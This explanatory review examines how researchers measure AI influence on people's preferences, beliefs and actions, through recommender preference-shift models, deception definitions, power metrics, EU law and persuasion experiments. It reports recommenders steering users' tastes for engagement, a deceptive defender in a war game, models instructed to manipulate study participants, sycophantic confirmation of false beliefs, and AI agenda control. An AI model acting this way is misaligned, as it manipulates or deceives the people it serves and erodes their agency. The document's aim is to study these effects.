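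When only one value is unknown, the error is proportional to the change in patience. If the AI had raised her discount factor from 0.88 to 0.9, the analyst would have found a rise from 14.7 to 15. A study looking for small changes in values could mistake this error for a real change. Some people would call patience a value, and by that standard one of her values did change, but the analyst's claim about the good would still be false.

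### When errors cancel between groups

Analysts who compare people with and without an AI's influence might hope that their model's errors cancel out because they are the same for both groups. If the AI has no effect on people or their options, the two groups behave alike on average, so any fixed model gives the same estimate for both, even if that estimate is wrong.

If the AI changes only how much people value things, whether the analyst measures that change correctly depends on the kind of error in the model. Suppose habit makes savers treat the steady fund as if it were worth 1 more to them than it is, and the analyst's model leaves this out. With β at 1, the analyst underestimates the value of the volatile fund by 1 in both groups, so the estimated difference between the groups is still correct.

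Suppose instead that everyone has a discount factor of 0.5, the analyst assumes 0.9, and the AI raises the value people place on a delayed good from 15 to 18. The analyst infers a rise from 8.3 to 10. The inferred percentage increase is correct, at 20%, because the error cancels in the ratio, but the inferred absolute increase is 1.7 instead of 3.

Errors don't cancel when the AI changes something that the model holds fixed. Random assignment can't keep the groups' patience, habits or beliefs alike once the AI has changed them in one group. If the assistant had broken the savers' habit of choosing the steady fund, the analyst would have wrongly inferred that the volatile fund had become worth 1 more to them.

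Hidden options cause the same problem. Suppose every saver values the volatile fund at 5, the steady fund at 4 and an index fund at 6. Savers without the assistant see all three, and with β at 1 they choose the index fund about 67% of the time and the volatile fund about 24% of the time. The assistant leaves out the index fund, so savers who rely on it never choose that fund and choose the volatile fund 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes that both groups had all three options will conclude that the assistant made the index fund worthless to savers, although it is still their favourite. If nobody in either group had known about the index fund, the analyst would have undervalued it equally in both and found no change.

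## What do existing measures of AI influence assume about the person?

Existing measures of AI influence make different assumptions about the person. Some assume that the rule by which she chooses stays fixed while her preferences can change. Others define her aims or beliefs by how she behaves. Still others set aside what she wants and measure how much she could achieve.

### Predicting what a recommender does to tastes

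Before releasing a new recommender system, a company may want to know how it will change users' tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict this from the records of older recommenders.

Their method represents a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers and describes each item of content by a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user. The recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues assume that she picks according to this rule:

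P(picks item x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × value of x)

This is Boltzmann rationality with a correction for what the recommender showed. Suppose 80% of the articles in a saver's feed are about volatile funds, and 80% of the articles she opens are too. Under this rule she has no preference for the topic, because the feed alone explains her clicks.

A neural network uses a user's past slates and choices to estimate how likely she is to have each possible set of preferences now. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of her next click, and training adjusts the network until these predictions match the recorded clicks. The researchers therefore have to specify how preferences lead to clicks, but not how preferences change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they use it to choose a slate, sample a click from the model's prediction, add both to the user's history,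 and repeat.

Tastes also change without a recommender, so a forecast needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use a person who could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. No such person exists, so they use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the changes that follow *natural preference shifts*. A cruder baseline is the user's initial preferences. With either baseline, the measure takes each item the user picked, subtracts its value under the baseline preferences from its value under her actual preferences, and adds up the differences. A high total means that she is choosing things she would otherwise have liked less.

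### Simulated users who drift

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real user's true preferences. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer it was to her preferences. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences that would be easier to satisfy with the feed they expected, and they expected future feeds to contain more of whatever was most common in the current one.

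The users also chose more reliably in some parts of the circle than in others. Their β had a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. People who choose reliably get more value from a slate, so moving users towards 270 degrees would help a recommender maximise long-term engagement.

The table shows the average total value of the items users picked, scored by three sets of preferences. The "short-sighted" recommenders maximised immediate reward, and the "long-term" ones planned ahead. Recommenders with a penalty also had to choose content that users would have valued under their initial and natural preferences.

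| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by showing people content that would have been worthless to them under the preferences they started with. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight.

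These scores use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers estimated the scores with their learned model instead, the long-term recommender with the penalty still scored higher than the one without it, but by less. The estimates were too high for the recommender without the penalty. They put its score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. A company that relied on the estimates would have picked the better system, but it would also have believed that the worse one was giving people things they would have liked anyway.

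The measure can also miss a large change in preferences. Suppose a recommender turns a user's preferences by 60 degrees and then shows her only items halfway between the old direction and the new one. Each item is worth the same to her under both sets of preferences, so the measure is zero.

### What the choice rule decides

Carroll and colleagues assume a choice rule because inferring preferences and learning how they change seems too difficult without one or some other assumption. An existing algorithm can learn both parts of such a model together, but only if the hidden state changes linearly and the analyst knows how many variables it contains. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a better algorithm would not be enough.

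They also tested the method with a wrong rule by giving it incorrect values of β for different parts of the circle. Its estimates of preferences stayed close to those of an ideal observer who knew exactly how preferences evolve, though larger errors in β gave worse results. This is a mild test, because the form of the rule was still correct. The simulated users still favoured items they valued more, and their preferences all had the same strength, differing only in direction.

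A savings app that used this method would face harder cases. If a new version of the app taught the saver to compare funds better, but the method still used the old β, it would report that her preferences had changed. If the feed contained equal numbers of articles about each fund, but the new version put the volatile fund at the top and she read only the first article, the method would infer that she strongly preferred that fund. The correction for the slate wouldn't help, because both funds would have the same share of it. In the simulations, the recommender did change people's reliability along with their preferences, but the method could separate the two because the researchers had given it the value of β at every point on the circle.

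New beliefs would also look like new preferences. The model allows a user's internal state to include beliefs, but only her preferences enter the choice rule. If she learns that the volatile fund pays out more often than she thought, she will click on it more, and the method can only treat this as a change in her preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call preferences is "a latent for instantaneous behavior", meaning a hidden cause of whatever the user does at that moment. This definition may be good enough for flagging a recommender for a closer look, but it is too broad to support the claim that the recommender changed what people want.

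They suggest improving the choice rule by checking how well it predicts clicks, which a company can observe. In their test, a more accurate β predicted clicks better. But Shah and colleagues showed in experiments that a model can predict actions well and still be wrong about preferences.

### A limit on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn a similar comparison into a rule for AI systems. They build on models in which a person's reward function changes as she interacts with an AI, and they describe her preferences as a state, θ, with layers that range from momentary wants to lasting values. Their *bounded-influence* constraint compares that state under the AI's policy π with the same state under a baseline policy π₀:

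Δ(t) = d( average θ at time t under π, average θ at time t under π₀ )

Here d is some measure of distance. Δ may never exceed a fixed maximum, which limits how fast preferences can shift, and the sum of Δ over time may not exceed a total budget. The right baseline depends on the setting. It could be minimal intervention or, for an AI tutor, a human tutor.

The formula averages before it compares, so opposite changes cancel out. An assistant that was equally likely to make the saver bolder or more timid could score zero, even if it always changed her.

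An analyst also can't observe θ. For this case, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the probabilities of the actions that people's preferences lead them to take in a fixed decision context. In practice, an analyst would give people the same choice with and without the AI's influence and compare what they do. The result is a behavioural effect labelled as a preference change.

One proposed distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 bit for probabilities that don't overlap at all. If the saver's chance of picking the volatile fund rises from 73% to 88%, the divergence is about 0.026 bits. A limit of 0.02 bits would forbid this rise whether the assistant caused it by teaching her to compare funds properly or by inflaming her desire for the prize. An assistant that changed her values without changing her choices would score zero.

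Fixing the context does not clearly rule out changes in belief. Kanwal and Tran include beliefs in the decision context elsewhere in the paper, but they also say that beliefs are as hidden as preferences. Their model does not separately represent how a person reasons, so any change in her planner has to appear as a change in her preferences or beliefs. The constraint would still cap how much an AI changes people's conduct, which a regulator might want for its own sake. Kanwal and Tran offer it as a sketch and leave others to choose the distance, the baseline and the limits.

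### Identifying decisions and aims by experiment

Causal models show which variables affect which, and some include people as decision-makers. The modeller must then specify which variables are decisions and which are the aims behind them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to settle this by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

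Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn about the change, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

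To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter cuts links in the model. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, yet the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is, so getting the cheese counts as an aim. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, an algorithm based on tests like these correctly identifies every decision and every aim.

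One of those assumptions is that every agent maximises expected utility in every decision, whatever the experimenter changes. This is a normative assumption about the planner. The experiments can't replace it, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if we know what a person would do in each of them.

A biased person can mislead the algorithm in several ways. If the saver buys the steady fund out of habit, whatever it pays, she doesn't adapt, so the algorithm doesn't treat her purchase as a decision, just as it doesn't treat the rock's position in the pipe as one. Suppose instead that the app awards a badge for buying certain funds. She takes the badges as a sign of good returns, and keeps following them out of habit after learning that they aren't. She would switch funds if the badges moved to different ones, even though the badges lead to nothing else, so the algorithm would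 list them among the things she values for their own sake.

The algorithm also doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones, because it tests whether a decision changes when its consequences change, but not whether it changes for the better. A saver who always picked the worse of two funds would adapt as systematically as one who always picked the better, so the algorithm would identify the fund's return as the aim of both. We could infer that either saver wants a higher return only by assuming that she maximises it.

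Kenton and colleagues point out that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and manipulable like tools in others. Their idea of adaptation could help measure this, because an experimenter can change what a fund charges, tell the savers, and see who switches. It is much harder to change what the savers want and see whether their behaviour follows. If savers without an assistant respond to a new fee and savers with one don't, the assistant has made them less responsive to the consequences of their choices. Measuring this behavioural effect doesn't require assuming that anyone maximises anything. But the experiment wouldn't show whether the savers with an assistant had stopped thinking about fees or reasonably expected it to do that for them.

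### Beliefs defined by actions

Ward and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of model to define AI deception. They define belief only in terms of behaviour. Roughly, a person believes a statement if she acts as she would after observing that it was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates definitions of this kind with a war game. A defender is either strong or weak, and an attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. An honest defender would retreat when weak, but suppose this one always defends. The attacker's best policy is to attack only after a retreat, so it never attacks. When the defender is weak, the attacker still acts as though the defender were strong, so under these definitions it has a false belief.

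In this framework, one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the statement, and the deceiver does not believe the statement. The test for intention is also behavioural. The weak defender counts as intending to prevent the attack because it would choose the honest policy if the attacker were going to hold back anyway.

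These definitions work less well when the person is biased. Suppose the saver would buy the volatile fund if she saw proof that it pays out more often than not, and would ordinarily stay away if she saw proof that it doesn't. An assistant says nothing untrue but gets her so excited that she buys the fund while knowing that the odds are poor. Because she acts as she would if the fund did pay out more often than not, she has a false belief under the definition. If the assistant was aiming for the purchase and doesn't itself believe the fund pays out that often, it counts as having deceived her. Most people would call this manipulation, but she isn't mistaken about anything.

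The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an assistant lies about the odds to a saver who buys the steady fund every month from habit. She believes the lie and buys the fund as usual. Her purchase doesn't depend on the statement, so according to the definition she has no belief about it and nobody has deceived her. An analyst could correct this by adding another decision to the model, such as what she tells a friend who asks about the fund, but would first have to suspect that she held the belief.

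Defining belief by behaviour is useful for studying an AI because researchers don't have to settle whether a machine has a mind. But when they apply the definition to a person, their conclusions about what she believes depend on how they assume she turns beliefs into actions.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Some researchers avoid asking what people want and instead measure what people could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. Their system doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals because, they argue, preferences change and are "non-identifiable". For this they cite Cao and colleagues' paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

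They measure a person's power in bits:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability that she reaches the goal)^ζ

Someone who can bring about any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, so a choice between two sure outcomes gives 1 bit. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. If ζ is 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, whose four possible outcomes are all different, has 0 bits.

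To calculate these probabilities, the system has to predict what the person would do if she had each goal. Its model assumes that with some probability she acts from habit or social norms, and that otherwise she follows the Boltzmann rule with a reliability of β. It also assumes that she expects the AI to take the worst action its past commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say this last assumption is not meant to be realistic, and that they include it to give the AI a reason to make commitments people can rely on. That is a sensible way to design an objective, but it makes the resulting number a poor description of the person.

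Suppose the saver's goal could be to own either the steady fund or the volatile one, and reaching it is worth 1. If she has no habits, β is 1 and ζ is 2, she reaches whichever goal she has 73% of the time, and her power is about 0.1 bits. Raising β to 2 increases her power to about 0.63 bits. An analyst who wrongly believed that an assistant had doubled her reliability would therefore credit it with a large increase in her power.

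The metric doesn't depend on what she actually wants. It would be the same before and after a conversation that reversed everything she wanted, provided she could pursue either goal as well as before. So it can't detect a change in values, and Heitzig and Potham don't claim that it can. But it still depends on how she would act if she wanted something else. If she buys the steady fund every month, she may prefer it and reliably choose what she prefers, in which case she has close to 1 bit of power. Or she may be acting purely from habit and would buy it whatever she wanted, in which case she has 0 bits. An AI that maximised the metric would have a reason to break her habit in the second case, and could mistake the first case for the second and intervene there too.

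Heitzig and Potham combine these individual figures, giving the most weight to people with little power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out axioms for a similar calculation, including that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total, and that some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another who is equally powerful. With this weighting, mistakes about people's habits or reliability affect the total most when those people already have the lowest estimated ability to pursue their goals.

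### Who has the power to decide

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published a measure for groups. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. They track *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. They measure how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

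In an investment committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions, all made up of humans. If AI systems replace two of the members, three votes are still enough, but nine of the ten coalitions now include an AI. Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end point, at which a single smallest coalition decides everything.

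RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. People can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can gain a place in them, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle, because people would not know about the options that an AI had left out. For example, an assistant might never mention index funds to someone choosing an investment.

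These metrics describe who decides, but not why the members want what they want. Suppose an AI adviser with no vote persuades all five people on the committee to prefer the volatile fund. The same groups of three can still settle every question, so the metrics don't change. They take preferences as given, as social choice theory usually does when it starts from each member's ranking of the options. They therefore don't need a model of how people reason. An analyst can often work out who is able to decide from the voting rules and the list of members.

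Boudreaux's suggested warning signs are more open to interpretation. One is how often people override an AI's recommendations. If the committee overrides its AI adviser in one case out of twenty, the AI may be very good, the members may have stopped checking its work, or the AI may have changed what they want until they agree with it. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

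### The legal test

The ban on manipulative systems in Article 5 of the EU AI Act depends on both an effect on people's behaviour and a judgement about how they reasoned. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the article on 4 February 2025 (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

The behavioural effect is that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. If a randomised trial finds that an assistant raises the share of savers who buy the volatile fund from 73% to 88%, then it changed some savers' decisions, but the trial doesn't show whose. Among the assistant's users who bought the volatile fund, between 17% and 31% would not otherwise have bought it. The share is 17% if the assistant put nobody off the fund, and 31% if it won over everyone who would otherwise have bought the steady fund while putting off some who would have bought the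 volatile one.

This is good evidence about the assistant but weak evidence about any particular saver. The Commission's guidelines make evidence about the assistant more useful. According to the law firm Freshfields, a practice can qualify through either its objective or its effect on people's behaviour, and a merely likely effect can be enough.

The act also requires that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and a regulator needs a standard of good reasoning to judge that. An assistant that teaches the saver to compare funds and one that exaggerates the volatile fund's chances can both raise her purchases from 73% to 88%. Both lead some savers to decisions they would not otherwise have made, but only the second makes anyone less informed. A regulator could establish that much by comparing the assistant's claims with the fund's record and checking whether savers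 believed them.

Impairment is harder to judge if everything the assistant said was true. Suppose it talks about poverty in old age until the saver is frightened enough to buy the volatile fund. The fear may have impaired her judgement, or it may have made her take seriously a risk she had been ignoring. To decide which, someone has to say how much weight a person reasoning well would give to the prospect of being poor. The act also requires the impairment to be appreciable, which sets a threshold on a scale that nobody has defined.

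The company that made the assistant could reply that the saver reasons as well as before but now cares more about retirement. This *new wants* explanation fits her purchases. On a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover a changed want by itself if the person can still understand and weigh the choice. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that the assistant changed what she values, but may have to prove that it impaired her ability to understand or weigh the choice.

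Evidence about the company's objective could make this easier. Internal documents might show that the company designed the assistant to frighten people into buying before they had compared the funds, and a regulator can read those documents without a model of how savers decide. The regulator would still have to judge whether a frightened saver's decision counts as impaired.

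## What have experiments on AI persuasion measured: beliefs, wants or acts?

Finding out how assistants affect people takes experiments, since a company's documents can show only the effects it intended. The most direct experiments measure acts that require people to give something up, such as donating money.

### Giving money to charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of skilled human persuader. In the last of their four experiments, 2,888 people had a text conversation of typically about ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a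 human. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people assigned to the AI were already more generous. Everyone had the same £1 and the same charity, so the AI didn't give anyone better options. Because the money was real, the experiment measured actual donations rather than stated intentions.

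Several explanations remain. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so participants may have come to believe that a pound does more good than they had thought. They may have come to care more about the children, or they may have stopped to think about a cause they already cared about. Or they may have felt it would be rude to refuse after ten minutes of friendly conversation. Such social pressure makes keeping the money less comfortable without changing how much anyone cares about the charity.

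Participants also rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven methods of persuasion, such as stirring emotion or drawing out commitments. The AI scored higher than the fundraisers on all 14, although its instructions called for only one of the methods. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings on everything, so the ratings don't help much in choosing an explanation.

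About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the fundraisers. This counts against a large and lasting change in how much people cared about the charity. But a belief about what a pound can achieve may fade too, and some people who had given once may have felt they had done their share.

### Signing a petition without changing one's mind

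*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and acts separately. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a topic such as child poverty or facial recognition. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a petition website and agree to receive updates. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

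If the AI got signatures by changing opinions, the versions that changed opinions most should have collected the most signatures, but the researchers found no sign of this. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others produced the largest, 23.7 points.

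These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero in a standard test, and with 15 versions it has to reach about 0.5. The correlations are also across versions of the AI rather than across people, so they don't show whether the people who signed were the ones who had changed their minds.

In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Supporters did not need to be won over to the cause, so the AI probably got them to act on a view they already held, which would be a change in their planners.

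The conversation may still have changed what she wanted. Signing takes time and brings unwanted emails. If the conversation made her care more about the cause relative to that nuisance, she would sign, but her answer when asked whether she supports the petition might not change. Her stated support may also have been near the top of the scale already, although the researchers' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the pattern.

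The eight strategies ranged from arousing moral outrage to planning when and where to act, yet their effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points. Much of the effect may therefore have come from what they had in common, such as several minutes of personal attention followed by a request.

### Choosing between a safe fund and a risky one

Akbulut and colleagues' study of manipulation includes a task much like the saver's. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in separate tasks on finance, health and public policy. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to an AI instructed to favour one of them, then divided the sum again. They could also stake a small bonus on the split they had chosen. A control group read cards that favoured one of the funds, so the study compares a one-sided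 conversation with one-sided reading rather than with no influence.

In the finance task, the AI was better than the cards at changing how people divided the money and at getting them to stake their bonus. In the health task, participants chose between two invented food supplements. An AI explicitly instructed to manipulate people reversed their preferences more often than the cards did. But there was no significant difference in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, or asked to see a health adviser. The AI may still have affected what people did, because the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive in the health task.

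Akbulut and colleagues call the changes in people's answers "belief change", which they define as a change in "internal belief or preference". Combining the two matters more for some questions than for others. The finance task asked participants how to split money between funds to maximise profit over five years, which gave everyone the same aim. If a participant followed that instruction, her own taste for risk was irrelevant, and a move towards the risky fund meant that she had changed her view of the funds or her way of comparing them. But probably not everyone followed it. Someone who cares only about the highest expected profit would put all her money in one fund, so a 60–40 split suggests that the participant was also trying to limit her losses.

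The health task asked which supplement people preferred. A participant who switched to the stronger sleeping tablet may have decided that it worked better, or may have become less bothered by feeling groggy in the morning. In the finance task, people could stake their bonus on either a cautious or a bold split between funds, so the act of staking it doesn't show which fund they favoured. It may show confidence in the split or a willingness to gamble a pound.

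### When a rating changes

Some opinion scales have this ambiguity in their wording. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and Carnegie Mellon, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the researchers had given the model a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. People who asked whether to start investing rated the statement that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is "generally beneficial".

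A saver could agree with this statement more strongly because she now expects higher returns or because she now minds losses less. Another statement, that overworking can improve life outcomes, depends on what the person counts as a good life. Shen and colleagues accept that people will interpret such statements differently, but argue that real manipulation also targets ambiguous beliefs. That is a fair defence of using these statements to test whether an AI can shift people's answers, but their ambiguity means the answers can't show whether the AI changed beliefs or values.

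The size of the shift is also hard to interpret. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, but the median change was close to zero. Everyone talked to the model, so there is no comparison group to show how much ratings vary when people answer the same question twice. If each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 14 points, the average change would be about 16 points even if the conversations had no effect. The true error is probably smaller. Four language models, including GPT-4o itself, could partly predict the changes from the transcripts, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But they were also given each person's first rating, and extreme first ratings tend to be followed by milder ones even when nobody has influenced the person.

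Analyzing the wording of conversations can't replace measuring their effects on people. Shen and colleagues tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the best of their scores correlated at only 0.14 with how far ratings moved. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to manipulate people on public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's answers and acts.

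Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. After a quarter of an hour listening to the case for a policy, they can guess why they are being asked the same question again. Comparing two persuaders who argue for the same side reduces this problem, because a wish to please the researchers should raise agreement in both groups. In the experiments on political attitudes by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI's lead over human debaters is therefore more reliable than its lead over an unrelated chat.

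In an unusually long follow-up to those experiments, the researchers questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as obliging or inattentive answers. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could have been obliging answers, facts that people later forgot, or enthusiasm that wore off. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and Shen and colleagues did not do one.

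Even strong evidence that AI persuades people through information would not show how much they reason about that information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, conditions with more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. They suggest three possible reasons why the number of claims matters: each claim may add something, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Someone who relies on the number of arguments is using a mental shortcut and may not have weighed any of them.

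### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

Paid participants in an experiment have less at stake than people who bring an AI their own problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

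They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about what lives there, leave her with the right facts but pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks. These cases correspond closely to changed beliefs, changed wants, and an act that doesn't express what she wants.

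The researchers define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI should not substitute values that someone else has chosen. Because a user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion and looked separately for signs that it had happened.

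| What might be distorted | What counts as potential | What counts as a sign that it happened | Conversations with such signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms false or questionable beliefs | The user acts on a false understanding | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user hands moral judgements over to the AI | The user expresses regret or resentment | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands value-laden decisions over to the AI | The user regrets an action, such as sending a message the AI wrote | 0.018% |

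Two of Anthropic's own models made these classifications. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test for a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with both "mild" and "severe".

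Using a user's regret as evidence of distortion relies on her own later judgement rather than the researchers' values, but it assumes that she understands her values better afterwards than she did at the time. A person may regret a message only because it got a cold reply, and someone who had fully adopted the AI's values would have nothing to regret. The failure to detect any distorted value judgements is therefore weak evidence that the AI didn't change people's values, since this method is most likely to miss a complete change.

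Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably lower bounds, because many users never come back to say they regret something. That holds only if the model wrongly flagged very few conversations. A rate of 0.018% is about 270 out of 1.5 million conversations, and one false alarm per ten thousand conversations would account for 150 of those 270.

The study also has no comparison group. The researchers found that the AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and some of those users might have kept the same beliefs without it. The study can show that an AI endorsed a user's belief that people were spying on her, but not what she would have believed without the AI.

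In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. An analyst who inferred people's wants from their approval would conclude that these conversations served them especially well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that approval may conflict with people's longer-term interests, but also that some people may want to defer to an AI.

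### When experimenters decide what people want

These researchers did not know what participants wanted. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving participants a reward function. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The influence came from the researchers and their software, not from an AI persuader. The researchers wanted people to compare behaviours in the way the training method assumes, so that it would infer the right rewards.

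Participants learned to play a driving game on a grid and how many points everything in it was worth. They then compared pairs of short routes. One common behavioural model, *partial return*, assumes that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another, based on *regret*, assumes that they prefer the route that departs less from the best possible play.

Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the goal, six moves away, earns 50. On one route, a car drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. On the other, it drives three moves straight towards the goal, for a score of −3. Someone who judges by partial return prefers the route with the coins. But the best final score still possible is 40 after that route and 44 after the direct one, so someone who judges by regret prefers the direct route. If an analyst wrongly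 assumed that this second person judged by partial return, her choice would seem to show that she disliked coins.

In one experiment, the researchers showed one group the points each route had earned, a second group each route's regret, and a control group neither. After exclusions, the groups had 39, 43 and 42 people. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw a measure, people's choices fitted that measure significantly better than the control group's choices did. In another experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the measures and choose by it. Both groups' choices again moved towards the measure they had learned.

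The groups had learned the same scoring and rules and were judging routes in the same game, so their planners best explain the difference in their stated preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered whether the displays simply helped people understand the scoring, and concluded that their full results don't support this. Participants may also have cared about things other than the score, such as finishing quickly, but random assignment makes the groups alike in this on average, and a number on a screen is unlikely to have changed what people cared about.

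Training people to fit the behavioural model did not always improve estimates of the rewards. People taught to judge by partial return fitted that model more closely than the control group, but the reward functions inferred from their choices led to comparatively poor play. The training also didn't always carry over to a new game with different scoring. People taught partial return still used it, but people taught regret fitted the regret model no better than the control group. The researchers suspect that learning a harder rule and then a new game had tired them out. An experimenter who measures a change in someone's planner in one task may therefore not find it in the next.

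This design rarely works outside the laboratory because nobody can decide for a saver how she feels about losing her deposit. Researchers can pay her according to how an imaginary portfolio performs, as in the South Korean pension experiment, but then they learn mainly how she pursues the payment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used displays that relied on knowing people's rewards, and they call having that knowledge "untenable" in practice.

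The design also can't show that an AI changed what someone wants, because it detects changes in reasoning by assuming that wants stay fixed. If an AI persuaded a player to stop caring about her score and enjoy the drive, the experimenters would record that she had become worse at the game.

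## Which extra evidence could tell a changed value from a changed decision?

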